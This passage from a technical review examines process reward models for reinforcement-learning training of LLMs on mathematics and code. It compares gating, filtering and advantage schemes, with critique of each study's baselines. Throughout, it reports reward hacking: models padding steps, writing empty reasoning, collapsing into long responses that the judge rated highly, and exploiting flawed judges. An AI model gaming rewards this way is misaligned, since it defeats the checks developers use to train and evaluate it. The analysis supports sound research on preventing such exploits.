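Rezaei Ravari and colleagues also compared other ways of using the same PRM, with four rollouts per question. PROGRS reached 74.1 per cent on MATH-500, compared with 65.7 for rewarding each step directly and 60.9 for converting the scores to rankings. They claim that PROGRS was best on all six tests, but in their table, subtracting a common average from every rollout did better on AIME 2024 and AMC 2023. They report no outcome-only result with four rollouts, so we can't tell whether the alternatives were worse than using no PRM at all.

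### Making every step a cost

Zhang, Shan and colleagues changed what the reward model predicts. Their *conditional reward model* estimates hₜ, the probability that a solution goes wrong at step t, given that it was sound until then. The reward for the step is

rₜ = log(1 − hₜ).

If h is 0.05, 0.10 and 0.40 for three steps, the rewards are −0.05, −0.11 and −0.51. Their sum, −0.67, is the logarithm of 0.95 × 0.90 × 0.60 = 0.51, the estimated probability that the answer is right. Lightman and colleagues scored finished solutions in much the same way. As with Clip, the reward for a step can't be greater than zero.

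The researchers trained the reward model on Math-Shepherd and then used it to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The table shows unweighted averages over the six tests.

| Reward | No outcome reward | With outcome reward |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 43.7 |
| Ordinary PRM | 36.9 | – |
| PURE | 42.2 | 46.7 |
| PRIME | – | 44.5 |
| Conditional reward model | 48.5 | 49.7 |

Combining conditional and outcome reward beat outcome reward alone on all six tests, by 3.3 to 10 points. This gain has broader support than PURE's headline gain. However, the paper reports no repeated training runs, and one result suggests that chance may have affected the scores. On AIME 2024, the model trained without an answer key solved 13 of 30 problems, three more than the model trained with one.

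An ablation shows that limiting the total reward is not enough. Taking the logarithm of an ordinary PRM's scores also prevented any step from earning more than zero, but responses soon became very short, and accuracy on MATH-500 was 71.4 per cent, compared with 77.8 for the conditional model. A reward that penalises every step favours short responses unless the reward model also detects that the problem is unsolved. Replacing the logarithm with 1 − hₜ in the conditional model also gave 71.4 per cent, so the better result depended on both the formula and how the reward model was trained.

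Zhang, Shan and colleagues justify the formula with *potential-based shaping*, a method of adding intermediate rewards that provably leaves the best strategy unchanged. This guarantee helps little here, and if there is no answer key, there is no original reward to preserve. With an answer key, the total is the outcome reward plus the logarithm of the estimated probability, which differs between responses. If a right answer is worth 1, a wrong answer outscores it whenever the reward model gives the wrong one more than e (about 2.7) times the right one's estimated probability of being correct.

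### Bounds, rankings and baselines

*Temporal difference* training offers a simpler way to limit what steps can earn. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *TDRM*, use it to pull each step's score towards the scores of the steps that follow, so that the scores change less abruptly. They then add a single step score, taken near the end of the response, to the outcome reward. The best process weight was 0.2, at which a right answer earns at least 0.8 and a wrong one at most 0.2. (The paper's formula and pseudocode disagree about which reward gets the weight. This follows its discussion of the results.)

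| Design | Is the total bounded? | Can a wrong answer outscore a right one? | Baseline and repetition |
|---|---|---|---|
| PURE | Yes, by the range of one step score | Yes | Same learning rate for hybrid and baseline; best checkpoint of each run |
| PRIME | No fixed limit | Yes, until retraining corrects it | One figure per test in Zhang, Shan and colleagues' comparison |
| PRPO | Yes, for each token | Yes | Different stopping points; length penalty in the baseline |
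| PROGRS | Yes | Not within a group, if λ ≤ 2 | Same settings for both; ten runs |
| Conditional reward model | Never above 0 | Yes, if rated over 2.7 times as likely to be right | No repeated training runs reported |
| TDRM | Yes, between 0 and 1 | Not at a process weight of 0.2 | Same 2,500 questions for both; one figure per test |

PROGRS does not make clear whether its ten runs, which look like the best evidence of repetition, came from training ten models or testing one model ten times. One caption refers to "evaluation runs". If the researchers repeated only the tests, the reported spread does not measure how much training results vary.

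A design that scores right answers above wrong ones may still improve little on outcome reward alone. On the seven models with a full comparison, TDRM's average over five tests was 0.1 to 6.5 points higher than that of outcome reward alone. On MATH-500, outcome reward alone did better for five of the seven. Much of TDRM's advantage came from AIME 2024 and AMC 2023, which have 30 and 40 problems but each count as much in the average as MATH-500, which has 500.

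The outcome-only baselines vary even more. Five of the papers trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B and tested it on MATH-500:

| Design | Untrained | Outcome only | With step scores | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PURE | 71.8 | 79.4 | 82.6 | 3.2 |
| PROGRS | – | 77.3 | 81.5 | 4.2 |
| Conditional reward model | – | 76.2 | 80.4 | 4.2 |
| TDRM | 63.6 | 73.2 | 74.6 | 1.4 |
| PRPO | 55.4 | 69.8 | 72.0 | 2.2 |

Step scores helped in every row, which would be unlikely if they had no effect, although papers that propose a method rarely report that it failed. The outcome-only results range from 69.8 to 79.4 per cent, a spread more than twice the largest gain. After training, PRPO's model is barely better than Cheng and colleagues' model was before training. Changing the prompt alone raised *TDRM*'s untrained model from 63.6 to 68.8 per cent, and the papers also used different training questions and length limits.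 A better-run outcome-only baseline might gain the same two to four points without any step scores.

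## Does it help to pay only when both the answer and the steps are right?

Most of the designs that change how steps earn credit still let good-looking steps raise the reward for a wrong answer. Liu and colleagues suggest that noisy step scores are one reason PRMs are prone to reward exploitation in training. The outcome gate and the strict gate both give wrong answers no credit for their steps. When a right answer has flawed steps, as in rollout B in the coin example, the outcome gate gives it less reward than a right answer with sound steps, and the strict gate gives it none.

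The two gates therefore block different exploits:

| Exploit | Outcome gate | Strict gate |
|---|---|---|
| Well-written steps that lead to a wrong answer | Earns nothing | Earns nothing |
| Guessing, or reaching the answer through flawed steps | Earns less than a sound solution | Earns nothing, if the checker sees the flaw |
| Padding a right answer with easy steps | Pays if padding raises the score | Never pays, and each extra step could fail |
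| Leaving steps out or merging them | Depends on the scorer | Pays, unless the checker requires the missing steps |

Neither gate helps when the answer checker and the PRM both accept a bad response. This happened in one of PURE's runs, which ended because both accepted repetitive responses with correct answers.

### An outcome gate for code

Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *ReCode*, tested an outcome gate on programming problems. An earlier version of the paper called the method Posterior-GRPO. The model writes out its reasoning and then a program, and the reward is

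r = f + o + o·s,

where f is 1 if the response has the right format, o is 1 if the program passes every test, and s is a score from 0 to 1 for the reasoning as a whole. To train the model that gives this score, the researchers had a 32-billion-parameter model write reasoning for each problem, then an improved version and a deliberately damaged one, for example with a factual error or a missing link. The reward model learned to prefer the better text in each pair.

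Over nine test scores, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct averaged 50.4 per cent before training, 54.9 with outcome and format reward, and 58.5 with the gated reward. The gated model did at least as well as the outcome-reward model on all nine. Nearly half of its gain over that model comes from the easy and medium problems of LiveCodeBench, a set of recent contest problems. Judging by the percentages, there were 41 easy and 53 medium problems, and the gated model solved seven more of them in total than the outcome-reward model. The gain on BigCodeBench was smaller, from 52.0 to 54.0 per cent. The paper gives one figure per test and doesn't report how scores varied across training runs.

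Removing the gate made results worse. When the researchers added the process score s to every response's reward, the average s rose to almost 1 within 50 updates, while accuracy on LiveCodeBench stagnated. A softer gate, which multiplied s by the share of tests the program passed, did better than adding s to every reward but worse than the full gate. These runs lasted 500 updates, compared with 1,600 in the main experiment.

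Fan and colleagues then used the same reward model, trained only on reasoning about code, to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B on mathematics. Accuracy on MATH-500 was 83.0 per cent with or without the process reward. The gated model scored 4 points higher on Minerva and solved two more of the 30 problems on AIME 2024.

### Two or three problems out of 46

Tu, Li and Wen (2026), in *H²R*, report larger effects from a similar gate. They collected 151 exam problems that each define a new concept and then ask three linked questions, the last usually a proof. During training, the model sees hints based on the first two questions. Another model, o3-mini, decides whether the final proof is correct and scores its reasoning from 1 to 5. With p as that score, the reward is

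r = 0.6 + 0.4 · min(1, p/4) if the proof is correct, and 0 otherwise.

With this hard gate, Qwen2.5-Math-7B solved 21 of 46 test problems (45.65 per cent) without hints at test time. It solved 19 with a soft gate, which gave wrong proofs some reward, and 18 with a plain linear mix. The gaps of 4.35 and 6.52 percentage points therefore amount to only two and three problems.

Runs of a single method can differ by that much. Across three random seeds, the hard-gate model solved 20, 21 and 22 problems, and the baseline trained without hints solved 11, 15 and 16.

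The paper's own settings provide another measure of the noise. Tu and colleagues sampled two rollouts per question. If they divided by the standard deviation, as standard GRPO does, then whenever the two rewards differ, the higher one becomes +1 and the lower one −1, however large the difference. Changing the 0.6 in the formula to 0.5 or 0.7 never changes which rollout earns more, so it should not affect training. Yet the three values gave 42.75, 45.65 and 42.03 per cent. Their average, 43.48, is equivalent to 20 problems, which would put the hard gate one problem ahead of the soft gate and two ahead of the linear mix.

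With two rollouts per question, the gate changes training only when both proofs are wrong. The judge can't give a wrong proof more than 3, so in the linear mix a wrong proof gets at most 0.3 and a correct one at least 0.7. A correct proof therefore scores higher than a wrong one with or without the gate. When both are wrong, the hard gate skips the question, while the linear mix reinforces whichever proof scored higher, at full strength. If 40 per cent of proofs are correct, both will be wrong in about 36 per cent of pairs. This is a good argument for a gate, although the test is too small to measure the benefit.

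Tu and colleagues also report that, without a gate, 34.2 per cent of wrong proofs scored 3 or more out of 5 for their reasoning, which they call the reward-hacking rate. Wrong proofs could score at most 3, so all of these scored exactly 3. Some of those scores may have been justified, because a proof that fails at its last step can contain a lot of sound reasoning.

The main reported improvement, from 30.4 to 45.6 per cent, comes mostly from the hints. When the researchers kept the gated reward but used hints from unrelated problems, three other models did about as well as their no-hint baselines.

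### Separate advantages for the answer and the reasoning

In a larger experiment, rewarding the steps only when the answer was also right barely beat rewarding the answer alone. *PAPO* (Tan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 mathematics problems. GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, compared each solution with a reference solution and scored its reasoning 0 if fatally flawed, 0.5 if it had minor problems and 1 if fully correct.

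Training on this score alone collapsed. Accuracy on OlympiadBench, a set of 674 olympiad problems, rose to 44.0 per cent over 300 updates. Responses then grew much longer, and accuracy eventually fell to 2.4 per cent while the judge's average score reached 1.0. Multiplying the score by the outcome prevented the collapse, but the result was only 0.4 points higher than with outcome reward alone.

Tan and colleagues' own method, PAPO, calculates two advantages and adds them:

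A = A_outcome + A_process.

The first is the usual GRPO advantage for the outcome reward. The second compares a right answer's process score only with those of the other right answers in the group, and is zero for wrong answers. The next table shows the results of applying three gates to the coin rollouts.

| Rollout | Product, o·s | *ReCode*'s sum, o + o·s | PAPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (right, 0.9) | +1.55 | +1.27 | +2.00 |
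| B (right, 0.4) | +0.20 | +0.68 | 0.00 |
| C (wrong, 0.8) | −0.88 | −0.98 | −1.00 |
| D (wrong, 0.2) | −0.88 | −0.98 | −1.00 |

PAPO separates A from B most sharply. It also did best in the ablation, which gives average accuracy over four samples per problem:

| Reward | OlympiadBench | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome only | 46.3 | 80.2 | 10.8 | 10.8 |
| Product | 46.7 | 80.2 | 12.1 | 10.2 |
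| Two advantages, process compared across all rollouts | 49.6 | 81.2 | 12.5 | 10.4 |
| PAPO | 51.3 | 82.3 | 15.8 | 13.1 |

The main comparison is better supported than most in this field. Tan and colleagues used three seeds and tested five models from two families, ranging from 3 to 14 billion parameters. PAPO beat outcome reward on OlympiadBench by 3.3 to 6.1 points and scored higher in 28 of 30 comparisons across all tests. They report each method's peak on OlympiadBench, which makes both methods look better. At the end of training on Qwen2.5-7B, the gap was 8.3 points because the outcome-only model's performance had declined.

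The paper's explanation is only partly convincing. As the model improves, more groups contain only right answers, and outcome reward gives no learning signal on them. On Qwen2.5-7B, the share of rollouts with zero advantage rose from about 40 to 69 per cent with outcome reward and was about 44 per cent with PAPO. This may well explain why PAPO beats outcome reward, but it can't explain why PAPO beats the product. When every answer is right, o is 1 throughout and both methods normalise the process scores, so their advantages are identical. PAPO's gain over the product must therefore come from groups that also contain wrong answers. In those groups, the large gap between right and wrong answers inflates the standard deviation, and the product leaves less of a difference between good and bad reasoning.

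It is also unclear why Fan and colleagues gained from a simple gate and Tan and colleagues did not. Their formulas differ in that the product gives zero to a right answer with fatally flawed reasoning, as it does to a wrong answer, while *ReCode* still gives that right answer the full outcome reward. But the tasks, scorers and base models differ too.

### How much the judge decides

PAPO's gain seems to depend on the content of the scores. When Tan and colleagues replaced them with random numbers, the model did worse than with outcome reward alone. When they scored right answers by length instead, accuracy peaked at 47.0 per cent and then fell to 40.5, while PAPO finished at 49.7 in the matching run. Switching to a finer rubric and a 120-billion-parameter judge raised peak accuracy from 51.3 to 54.7 per cent, but the test did not separate the effects of the two changes.

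The outcome-only baseline had no access to a judge or to reference solutions, so part of the gain may come from the extra information. PAPO's responses also grew to about 4,600 tokens, compared with up to 1,700 for the product. Longer responses need more compute in training and in use, and the paper does not adjust for this. *ReCode*'s responses on LiveCodeBench were 23.4 per cent shorter than with outcome reward. Its reward model was trained on pairs in which the better text often had redundant steps removed. An outcome gate prevents wrong answers from earning reward for features the scorer favours, but rewarding those features in right answers still affects how the model writes.

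Comparing right answers only with each other also magnifies the effect of scoring errors. On 332 right answers to MATH-500 problems, the judge's score matched the majority of three human annotators 94.6 per cent of the time. If the other 5.4 per cent are mistakes and occur independently, about 36 per cent of groups with eight right answers contain at least one. If the judge wrongly gives 0.5 to one of eight perfect solutions, that solution's advantage is −2.65, compared with −1 for a wrong answer when half of the group is right.

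In mixed groups, a penalty this large can push a right answer below a wrong one if there are enough rollouts. With the eight that Tan and colleagues used, the penalty is never quite large enough to do this, but with 16 it can be. If 11 of the 16 answers are right and one of them has a lower process score than the other ten, its advantage is 0.67 − 3.16 = −2.49, compared with −1.48 for a wrong answer. *Priority-Preserving Advantage Aggregation for Multi-Reward Policy Optimization* (2026) addresses a related problem with a different method, also abbreviated PAPO. That method combines two advantages in a way that stops the secondary one from reversing the sign of the main one.

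### A strict gate with an exact checker

Zhang and colleagues trained a model from scratch on their synthetic arithmetic problems with 2 to 10 operations. They then applied GRPO on problems with 11 to 14 operations, using outcome reward alone, one of several weighted sums, or the strict gate, and tested the resulting models on problems with up to 20 operations.

On problems with 15 to 20 operations, adding process information raised Pass@1 by 4 to 5 points. The best weighted sum put 0.2 on the outcome and 0.8 on the process score. Zhang and colleagues write that rewarding a solution only when both the answer and the steps were right improved results substantially further, but they show the results for each reward only in a chart. The trained models also made fewer structural errors, such as leaving out a quantity or deriving it from the wrong ones.

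With learned or model-based scorers, much smaller process weights worked best, at 0.2 for TDRM and 0.3 for SCRIBE. This is probably because Zhang and colleagues' checker is exact, so a fluent but empty step gets no reward. A model also can't improve its chances by writing less, because every quantity in the reference graph has to appear and extra steps aren't penalized.

The models have 100 million parameters and were trained only on problems of this kind, all written in the format that the program reads. The test, like the strict gate, also counts a response as correct only if all of its reference steps are right, so some of the gain could come from responses whose final answers were already right and whose steps now match the graph. The experiment shows that a strict gate can work when the checker makes almost no mistakes, which is rare outside synthetic problems.

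### What a strict gate costs when the checker makes mistakes

Rewarding a solution only if a checker accepts every step turns small error rates per step into large ones per solution. If the checker wrongly rejects each valid step with probability e, independently of the others, a sound solution with n steps passes with probability (1 − e)ⁿ. With an error rate of 3 per cent and 20 steps, that is 0.97²⁰, or about 54 per cent. The table shows how often sound solutions of different lengths pass.

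| Valid steps wrongly rejected | 5 steps | 10 steps | 20 steps | 40 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 98% | 95% | 90% | 82% |
| 1% | 95% | 90% | 82% | 67% |
| 3% | 86% | 74% | 54% | 30% |
| 5% | 77% | 60% | 36% | 13% |

If the checker's errors were independent, it could reject only about one valid step in 400 for 95 per cent of sound 20-step solutions to pass. In practice, errors tend to cluster, since a checker that wrongly rejects one step of a solution may reject several. Clustering lets more sound solutions pass, but it also creates a bias, because solutions in a style that the checker often misjudges will rarely be rewarded, and training will make that style less common.

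The checker's errors also favour short solutions. Suppose a model has a careful 20-step method that is right 90 per cent of the time and a quick 10-step method that is right 70 per cent of the time. Suppose also that the steps are valid whenever the answer is right. Outcome reward favours the careful method. Under a strict gate whose checker wrongly rejects 3 per cent of valid steps, the careful method earns an average of 0.90 × 0.54 = 0.49 and the quick one 0.70 × 0.74 = 0.52, so training would make the model less accurate. The model could also keep the careful method but write its 20 steps as five longer ones, which would all pass 86 per cent of the time if the checker's error rate per step stayed the same.

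*Walk Before You Run! Concise LLM Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a failed attempt to reward shorter responses more than longer ones in the same group, in addition to rewarding accuracy. The model learned to leave its reasoning section empty and guess. Requiring both the answer and the steps to be right encourages brevity only indirectly, but a step checker has nothing to reject when a solution has no written steps.

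On hard questions, rewarding only rollouts with both a right answer and right steps also removes much of the training signal. If 5 per cent of rollouts reach the right answer, a group of eight contains at least one right answer 34 per cent of the time. If all the right answers have sound steps but the checker passes only 54 per cent of them, the figure falls to 20 per cent, and the model learns nothing from the other groups. When Zhang and colleagues trained on problems with 17 to 20 operations, which their starting model almost never solved, the reward barely rose.

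Easy questions have the opposite problem. If 90 per cent of rollouts have right answers and sound steps, about 57 per cent of groups of eight contain both right and wrong answers. When a strict gate uses the same checker, 99 per cent of groups contain both rewarded and unrewarded rollouts. The additional differences all come from the checker's mistakes, so the signal is no richer.

The calculations so far assume that every right answer comes from sound reasoning, which may not hold in practice. Fan and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini judge the reasoning behind 33,146 programs, leaving out programs that did not follow their stated reasoning. Of the 8,184 programs that passed all tests, the judge found flawed reasoning in 5,051, or 62 per cent. A strict gate using this judge would give those 5,051 programs no reward.

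The judge's verdicts are also weak predictors of whether a program works. Programs passed 27 per cent of the time when the judge found their reasoning flawless and 23 per cent of the time when it found flaws. Fan and colleagues call the association highly significant, but that reflects the large sample rather than a large effect. A gap of four percentage points means that either the judge often misreads the reasoning or many of the flaws are harmless. Harmless flaws are the more likely explanation, because the judge agreed with human reviewers in 91 of 100 cases. If so, most of a strict gate's penalties would fall on programs that work, for flaws that rarely matter.

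A softer rule can limit the damage from a single rejected step. For mathematics, *BoT-GRPO* (2026) combines an outcome reward with step scores, but gives step credit only for steps before the first rejection. If the checker wrongly rejects 3 per cent of correct steps, a correct 20-step solution would keep about 74 per cent of its step credit on average, as well as its full outcome reward. The rule still favours short solutions, but a checker error no longer makes a correct solution look like a failure.

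## Is it safer to use step scores to choose training examples than to pay for them?

Gates still put step scores into the reward, so a scoring error changes how much an update raises or lowers a rollout's probability. PROF, Ye and colleagues' filter from the coin example, avoids this by using the scores only to choose rollouts. In the main experiments, the model writes eight rollouts per question and PROF keeps four, as close as possible to two right and two wrong. It ranks the right answers by average step score, but moves any with only one step, or with 30 or more, to the bottom. The PROF-BOTH version also ranks the wrong answers, while the PROF-POS version picks them at random. GRPO then trains the model on the four rollouts using only the outcome reward.

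If six of the eight answers are right, PROF keeps the two right answers with the best step scores and both wrong ones. If only two are right, it keeps both, however poor their steps. The PRM therefore affects the choice of right answers mainly on easy questions. When a model answers a question correctly 10 per cent of the time, 93 per cent of the groups with any right answers have only one or two, and PROF keeps all the right answers in those groups. In *ProcessBench*, experts also found flawed reasoning behind right answers most often on hard questions.

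Keeping solutions that reach the right answer through flawed reasoning may help. *FAPO* describes them as stepping stones that let a model improve quickly early in training. Penalising them led to a better model, but the gains took longer to appear.

### What PROF gained

Ye and colleagues trained three models on problems from NuminaMath, a large collection that ranges from school exercises to olympiad questions. The table shows average accuracy over five mathematics tests, with 16 sampled responses per problem.

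| Model | Untrained | Outcome only | Weighted sum | PROF-POS | PROF-BOTH |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 19.5 | 37.2 | 35.3 | 40.2 | 39.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 23.4 | 49.9 | 47.3 | 50.6 | 51.7 |
| LLaMA-3.2-3B-Instruct | 11.6 | 23.6 | 15.7 | 25.4 | 22.7 |

The weighted sum did worse than outcome reward alone on all three models. On the 7-billion-parameter model, the samples soon lost almost all their variety, and responses grew long and repetitive. PROF kept response length under control with the same PRM. In an earlier abstract, Ye and colleagues emphasised a gain of more than 4 per cent compared with such blended rewards. The better version of PROF beat outcome reward alone by 3.0 points on the smallest model and by 1.8 on each of the other two.

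PROF-BOTH scored 0.9 points lower than outcome reward on the LLaMA model. The PRM was trained on text from Qwen models, so it may score LLaMA's steps inaccurately, and PROF-BOTH also uses those scores to select which wrong answers to penalise. PROF-POS applies the PRM only to right answers.

On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the evidence is better for PROF-BOTH than for PROF-POS. PROF-BOTH beat outcome reward by 1.5 to 2.3 points on each of the three largest tests. PROF-POS was slightly worse than outcome reward on four of the five tests, and its lead in the average comes entirely from the 30 problems of AIME 2024. Its results also seem to contain an error. The five scores average 50.4, not 50.6, and four of them are identical to those of a variant in the appendix that doesn't balance right and wrong answers.

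### Compute, tuning and the PRM's contribution

These runs did not use equal compute. Ye and colleagues count 16 units per question for GRPO with four rollouts and 28 for PROF. They count scoring a rollout as one unit, which is reasonable when the PRM and the model are the same size, but the PRM is nearly five times as large as the 1.5-billion-parameter model. If the compute for scoring rises in proportion, PROF uses about 57 units for that model, more than three times as much as GRPO, so the biggest gain came with the biggest increase in compute.

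A fairer test on Qwen2.5-Math-7B compared the methods at matched compute. Both sampled 16 rollouts, and PROF trained on half of them. Ye and colleagues plot accuracy against total compute and report that PROF's gain was larger by almost 2 per cent. The advantage was especially clear on problems that the untrained model never solved. This is the paper's best evidence that filtering is worth the compute it uses, but no training runs were repeated in the reported results.

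A gain of that size is hard to establish from single runs. Singh, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?*, did 1,668 runs on six small models because they expected gains no larger than the variation between random seeds. They tested a filter that chooses questions instead of rollouts, favouring questions the model should get right about half the time. With the same number of generated tokens, the filter gained 1.7 points on one model and 0.8 on another. Plain GRPO with twice the initial learning rate came within half a point of the filter.

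In the same study, a step reward based on sampled continuations led outcome reward by 1.5 points after equal numbers of updates, but trailed it by 14.3 points at equal numbers of tokens, because the continuations used 91 per cent of the step-reward method's tokens. PROF avoids this token use because an existing PRM can score a rollout without generating continuations.

Oversampling can also help without a PRM. If a model gets a question right 10 per cent of the time, a group of four rollouts contains both right and wrong answers 34 per cent of the time, and a group of eight 57 per cent. Ye and colleagues therefore included a control that samples extra rollouts and discards some at random. This control did only slightly better than GRPO, which suggests that most of PROF's gain comes from the PRM's ranking.

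Their other ablations show where the ranking helps:

- Filtering only the wrong answers by step score worked less well than filtering only the right ones.
- Ranking all rollouts together gave the worst results of the variants tested. Wrong answers often contain several sound steps, so their high step scores conflict with their outcome, and the filter removed too many of them.
- On the 7-billion-parameter model, keeping the original proportions of right and wrong answers gave 50.6 per cent, compared with 51.7 for the balanced version.

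The quality of the PRM seems to matter less. With a weaker PRM of 1.5 billion parameters, PROF-POS reached 51.0 per cent and PROF-BOTH 50.5, down from 51.7 for PROF-BOTH with the stronger PRM. Almost all of that drop came from AMC 2023, which has only 40 problems. In Ye and colleagues' table, the weighted sum scored 47.5 per cent with the weaker PRM and 47.3 with the stronger, although they write that it suffered from the weaker one.

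### What the filter removes

To see what PROF discards, Ye and colleagues had Claude judge 2,000 responses from the untrained Qwen2.5-Math-7B. It found flawed reasoning in 26.28 per cent of those with right answers. Dropping the half with the lowest step scores removed 65.88 per cent of the flawed ones. For 1,000 right answers, that works out as follows:

| Right answers | Sound | Flawed | Flawed share |
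|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 | 737 | 263 | 26.3% |
| Dropped | 327 | 173 | 34.6% |
| Kept | 410 | 90 | 17.9% |

Dropping the half of the solutions that the PRM ranks lowest removes about two thirds of the flawed ones. Dropping a random half would remove 50 per cent of them, and a perfect ranking would remove them all. About two thirds of the dropped solutions are sound, and more than a sixth of those kept are flawed.

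Such a poor ranking can be acceptable in a filter because dropping a sound solution wastes the compute spent on it but does not train the model to avoid it. If a strict gate rejected the same 327 sound solutions, they would get the same reward as wrong answers, and GRPO would make the model less likely to produce them.

*Drop the Act* (2026) combines the two approaches. It uses a small frozen classifier to flag right answers whose written reasoning seems mostly for show. A flagged rollout counts as a zero when GRPO calculates the group's average, but the model isn't updated on it. In the coin example, if the classifier flagged only B, A would get +1.73, B would get 0, and C and D would each get −0.58. The strict gate would give the same values except for B, which would get −0.58.

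After training, Ye and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to audit test solutions that reached the right answer. It found flaws in 8 per cent of those from the outcome-only model and 6 per cent of those from PROF. The paper gives no sample size for this audit, and small differences in the judge's false-alarm rate could erase or enlarge the two-point gap. If this audit is roughly comparable to the one that found flaws in 26 per cent of the untrained model's solutions, outcome reward alone accounts for most of the improvement.

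The audit prompt counts skipped steps as flaws, and PROF's solutions contain more steps. So some of the two-point difference could come from writing out more of the work, which is useful to a reader but doesn't mean the model made fewer mistakes.

Sampled continuations show a larger difference. Ye and colleagues took problems that both models had solved and continued each solution eight times from every step. PROF's steps led to the right answer more often on all five tests, by 9.2 to 37.4 per cent. But a step can often lead to the right answer without being valid. The number of steps also affects this measure, since dividing the last part of a solution into many small steps raises its average, because the answer is nearly certain by then.

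### Harder to exploit, but not immune

PROF uses step scores only to rank rollouts, so unlike in a weighted sum, they can't raise the reward for any answer, right or wrong. A rollout that outscores the others by 0.01 is treated the same as one that outscores them by 100. Ye and colleagues also ranked rollouts by the sum of their step scores, which ruined training when Gao and colleagues used it as a reward. With this sum as a filter, the 7-billion-parameter model still scored 50.6 per cent, slightly more than with outcome reward alone.

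Noise does less harm for the same reason. If all the answers in a group are right, PROF gives the ones it keeps equal rewards, so GRPO has no tiny score differences to magnify and makes no update. PROF therefore can't learn from these groups, where PAPO got much of its additional signal.

PROF's limits on the number of steps also protect against exploits. They put one-step solutions and heavily padded ones at the bottom of the ranking, and exploits took these forms in earlier experiments. Ye and colleagues describe no such limits for their weighted sum, so some of the difference in stability may come from the limits rather than from filtering.

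PROF-BOTH also has its own weakness. If the PRM overrates fluent nonsense in a wrong answer, the filter drops that answer, so the model isn't penalized for the nonsense.

Choosing training examples is a form of optimisation. *Is it RL or Data?* (2026) cites studies in which fine-tuning on filtered samples from the current model performed close to GRPO. If filtering by answer can change a model that much, filtering by step score can move it towards whatever the PRM rates highly.

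Even a slight preference in the PRM can build up over repeated rounds of training. Suppose a model's right answers are split evenly between two equally sound styles, and the PRM scores the first style higher in 60 per cent of pairs that contain one answer of each. In each round, researchers sample two right answers per question, keep the one with the higher score, and train the model until its answers match the mix they kept. The first style makes up 55 per cent of right answers after one round and 89 per cent after ten, although both styles earn the same outcome reward.

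Two of Ye and colleagues' experiments show this pressure. In one, they rewarded only the outcome, but replaced the PRM with a count of steps and dropped the solutions with the fewest. The number of steps rose sharply during training and then suddenly fell. Average accuracy ended at 47.6 per cent, 2.3 points lower than with outcome reward without this selection.

In the other, they kept four rollouts per question but increased the number sampled from 4 to 16. Accuracy rose at first and then fell. It began to fall later with PROF-POS than with PROF-BOTH, only after 12 rollouts. Ye and colleagues interpret this as a trade-off between better reasoning and reward exploitation. Stricter selection gives PRM errors more influence. If scores follow a normal distribution, keeping the top half raises the average score by 0.8 standard deviations, and keeping the top quarter by 1.27.

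### Fine-tuning on solutions with sound steps

Filtering is older and simpler in *rejection sampling fine-tuning*, where a model learns to imitate selected solutions, as in DeepMind's expert iteration. The usual filter keeps solutions with correct answers, so a step-based filter should be judged by whether it chooses better among those solutions.

In *StepWiser*, Xiong, Zhao and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a version of Qwen2.5-7B that marks off its own steps. For each question, they trained it on the correct solution with the highest average step score. They compared PRMs that only classify each step with PRMs that write out their reasoning before each verdict, and trained several of each on different kinds of label. The table shows accuracy after fine-tuning.

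| Selection | MATH-500 | 1,000 NuminaMath problems |
|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 75.6 | 44.6 |
| Right answer only | 76.6 | 45.2 |
| Right answer, classifier scores | 78.2–78.4 | 45.2–45.7 |
| Right answer, written judgments | 79.0–79.4 | 46.1–46.8 |

With the filter that had the best average, the trained model solved 14 more problems on MATH-500 than with answer-only selection, and 15 more on the other test. Much better error detection brought only a modest further gain. On *ProcessBench*, a judge that wrote out its reasoning scored 60.5 and the corresponding classifier scored 35.7, but the models trained on their selections differed by only a point on average. The step filters also took more compute than the answer-only rule, because training the PRMs required many sampled continuations.

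Ye and colleagues found a similar advantage when they applied PROF to RAFT++, a method that trains only on correct answers. With eight rollouts per question, ordinary RAFT++ averaged 37.75 per cent, and RAFT++ with PROF, which kept at most four of the eight, averaged 39.29 per cent.

A stricter rule keeps a solution only if its answer and all its steps pass. *Reliable Self-Improvement Training by Verifying Reasoning, Not Just Answers* (2026) applies this rule by using a program to recompute the arithmetic. In its example, a solution reaches the correct answer, 45, after writing that 9 × 5 = 50. Answer-only filtering keeps this solution, but the strict filter rejects it. According to the paper, the cleaner data kept accuracy rising from round to round. But recomputation can't reveal a missing case or an unjustified generalisation if the arithmetic is correct.

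Step scores can also make failed attempts useful for training. *Step Rejection Fine-Tuning* (Slinko, Zavidnyi and colleagues, 2026) trained a 32-billion-parameter model to fix software by imitating 5,000 successful and 5,000 failed runs of a stronger system. Claude 4 Sonnet labelled the steps of the failed runs. The model was not trained to imitate the harmful steps, but it still saw them in context, so it could learn to recover from mistakes without learning to make them.

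| Training data | Issues resolved, % |
|---|---|
| Successful runs only | 30.9 |
| All runs, no steps skipped | 28.5 |
| All runs, harmful steps skipped in failed runs | 32.2 |
| All runs, harmful steps skipped in every run | 29.4 |

The gain over answer-only filtering is 1.3 points, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 0.4 to 2.3. However, Slinko and colleagues found that models trained with different seeds differed by 1.1 points on average, and they repeated the training only for models that learned from failed runs alone. For those models, skipping harmful steps also helped, by 1.1 points.

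Claude's labels were inaccurate. On 444 steps that the researchers labelled by hand, it found only 28 per cent of the harmful ones, and 40 per cent of the steps it flagged as harmful were not. These errors may explain why skipping flagged steps in successful runs hurt performance. Successful runs probably contain fewer harmful steps, so a larger share of the flags would be mistakes.

A poor PRM can also select worse training examples than random selection would. In *ReasonFlux-PRM*, Zou, Yang and colleagues (2025) used several PRMs to select 1,000 solutions each from a pool of 59,000, then fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on each set. The solutions were long traces from a reasoning model, full of detours and corrections, while most PRMs are trained on tidy final solutions.

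| Selection | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | MATH-500 | GPQA-Diamond (science) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 16.7 | 20.0 | 68.4 | 34.8 |
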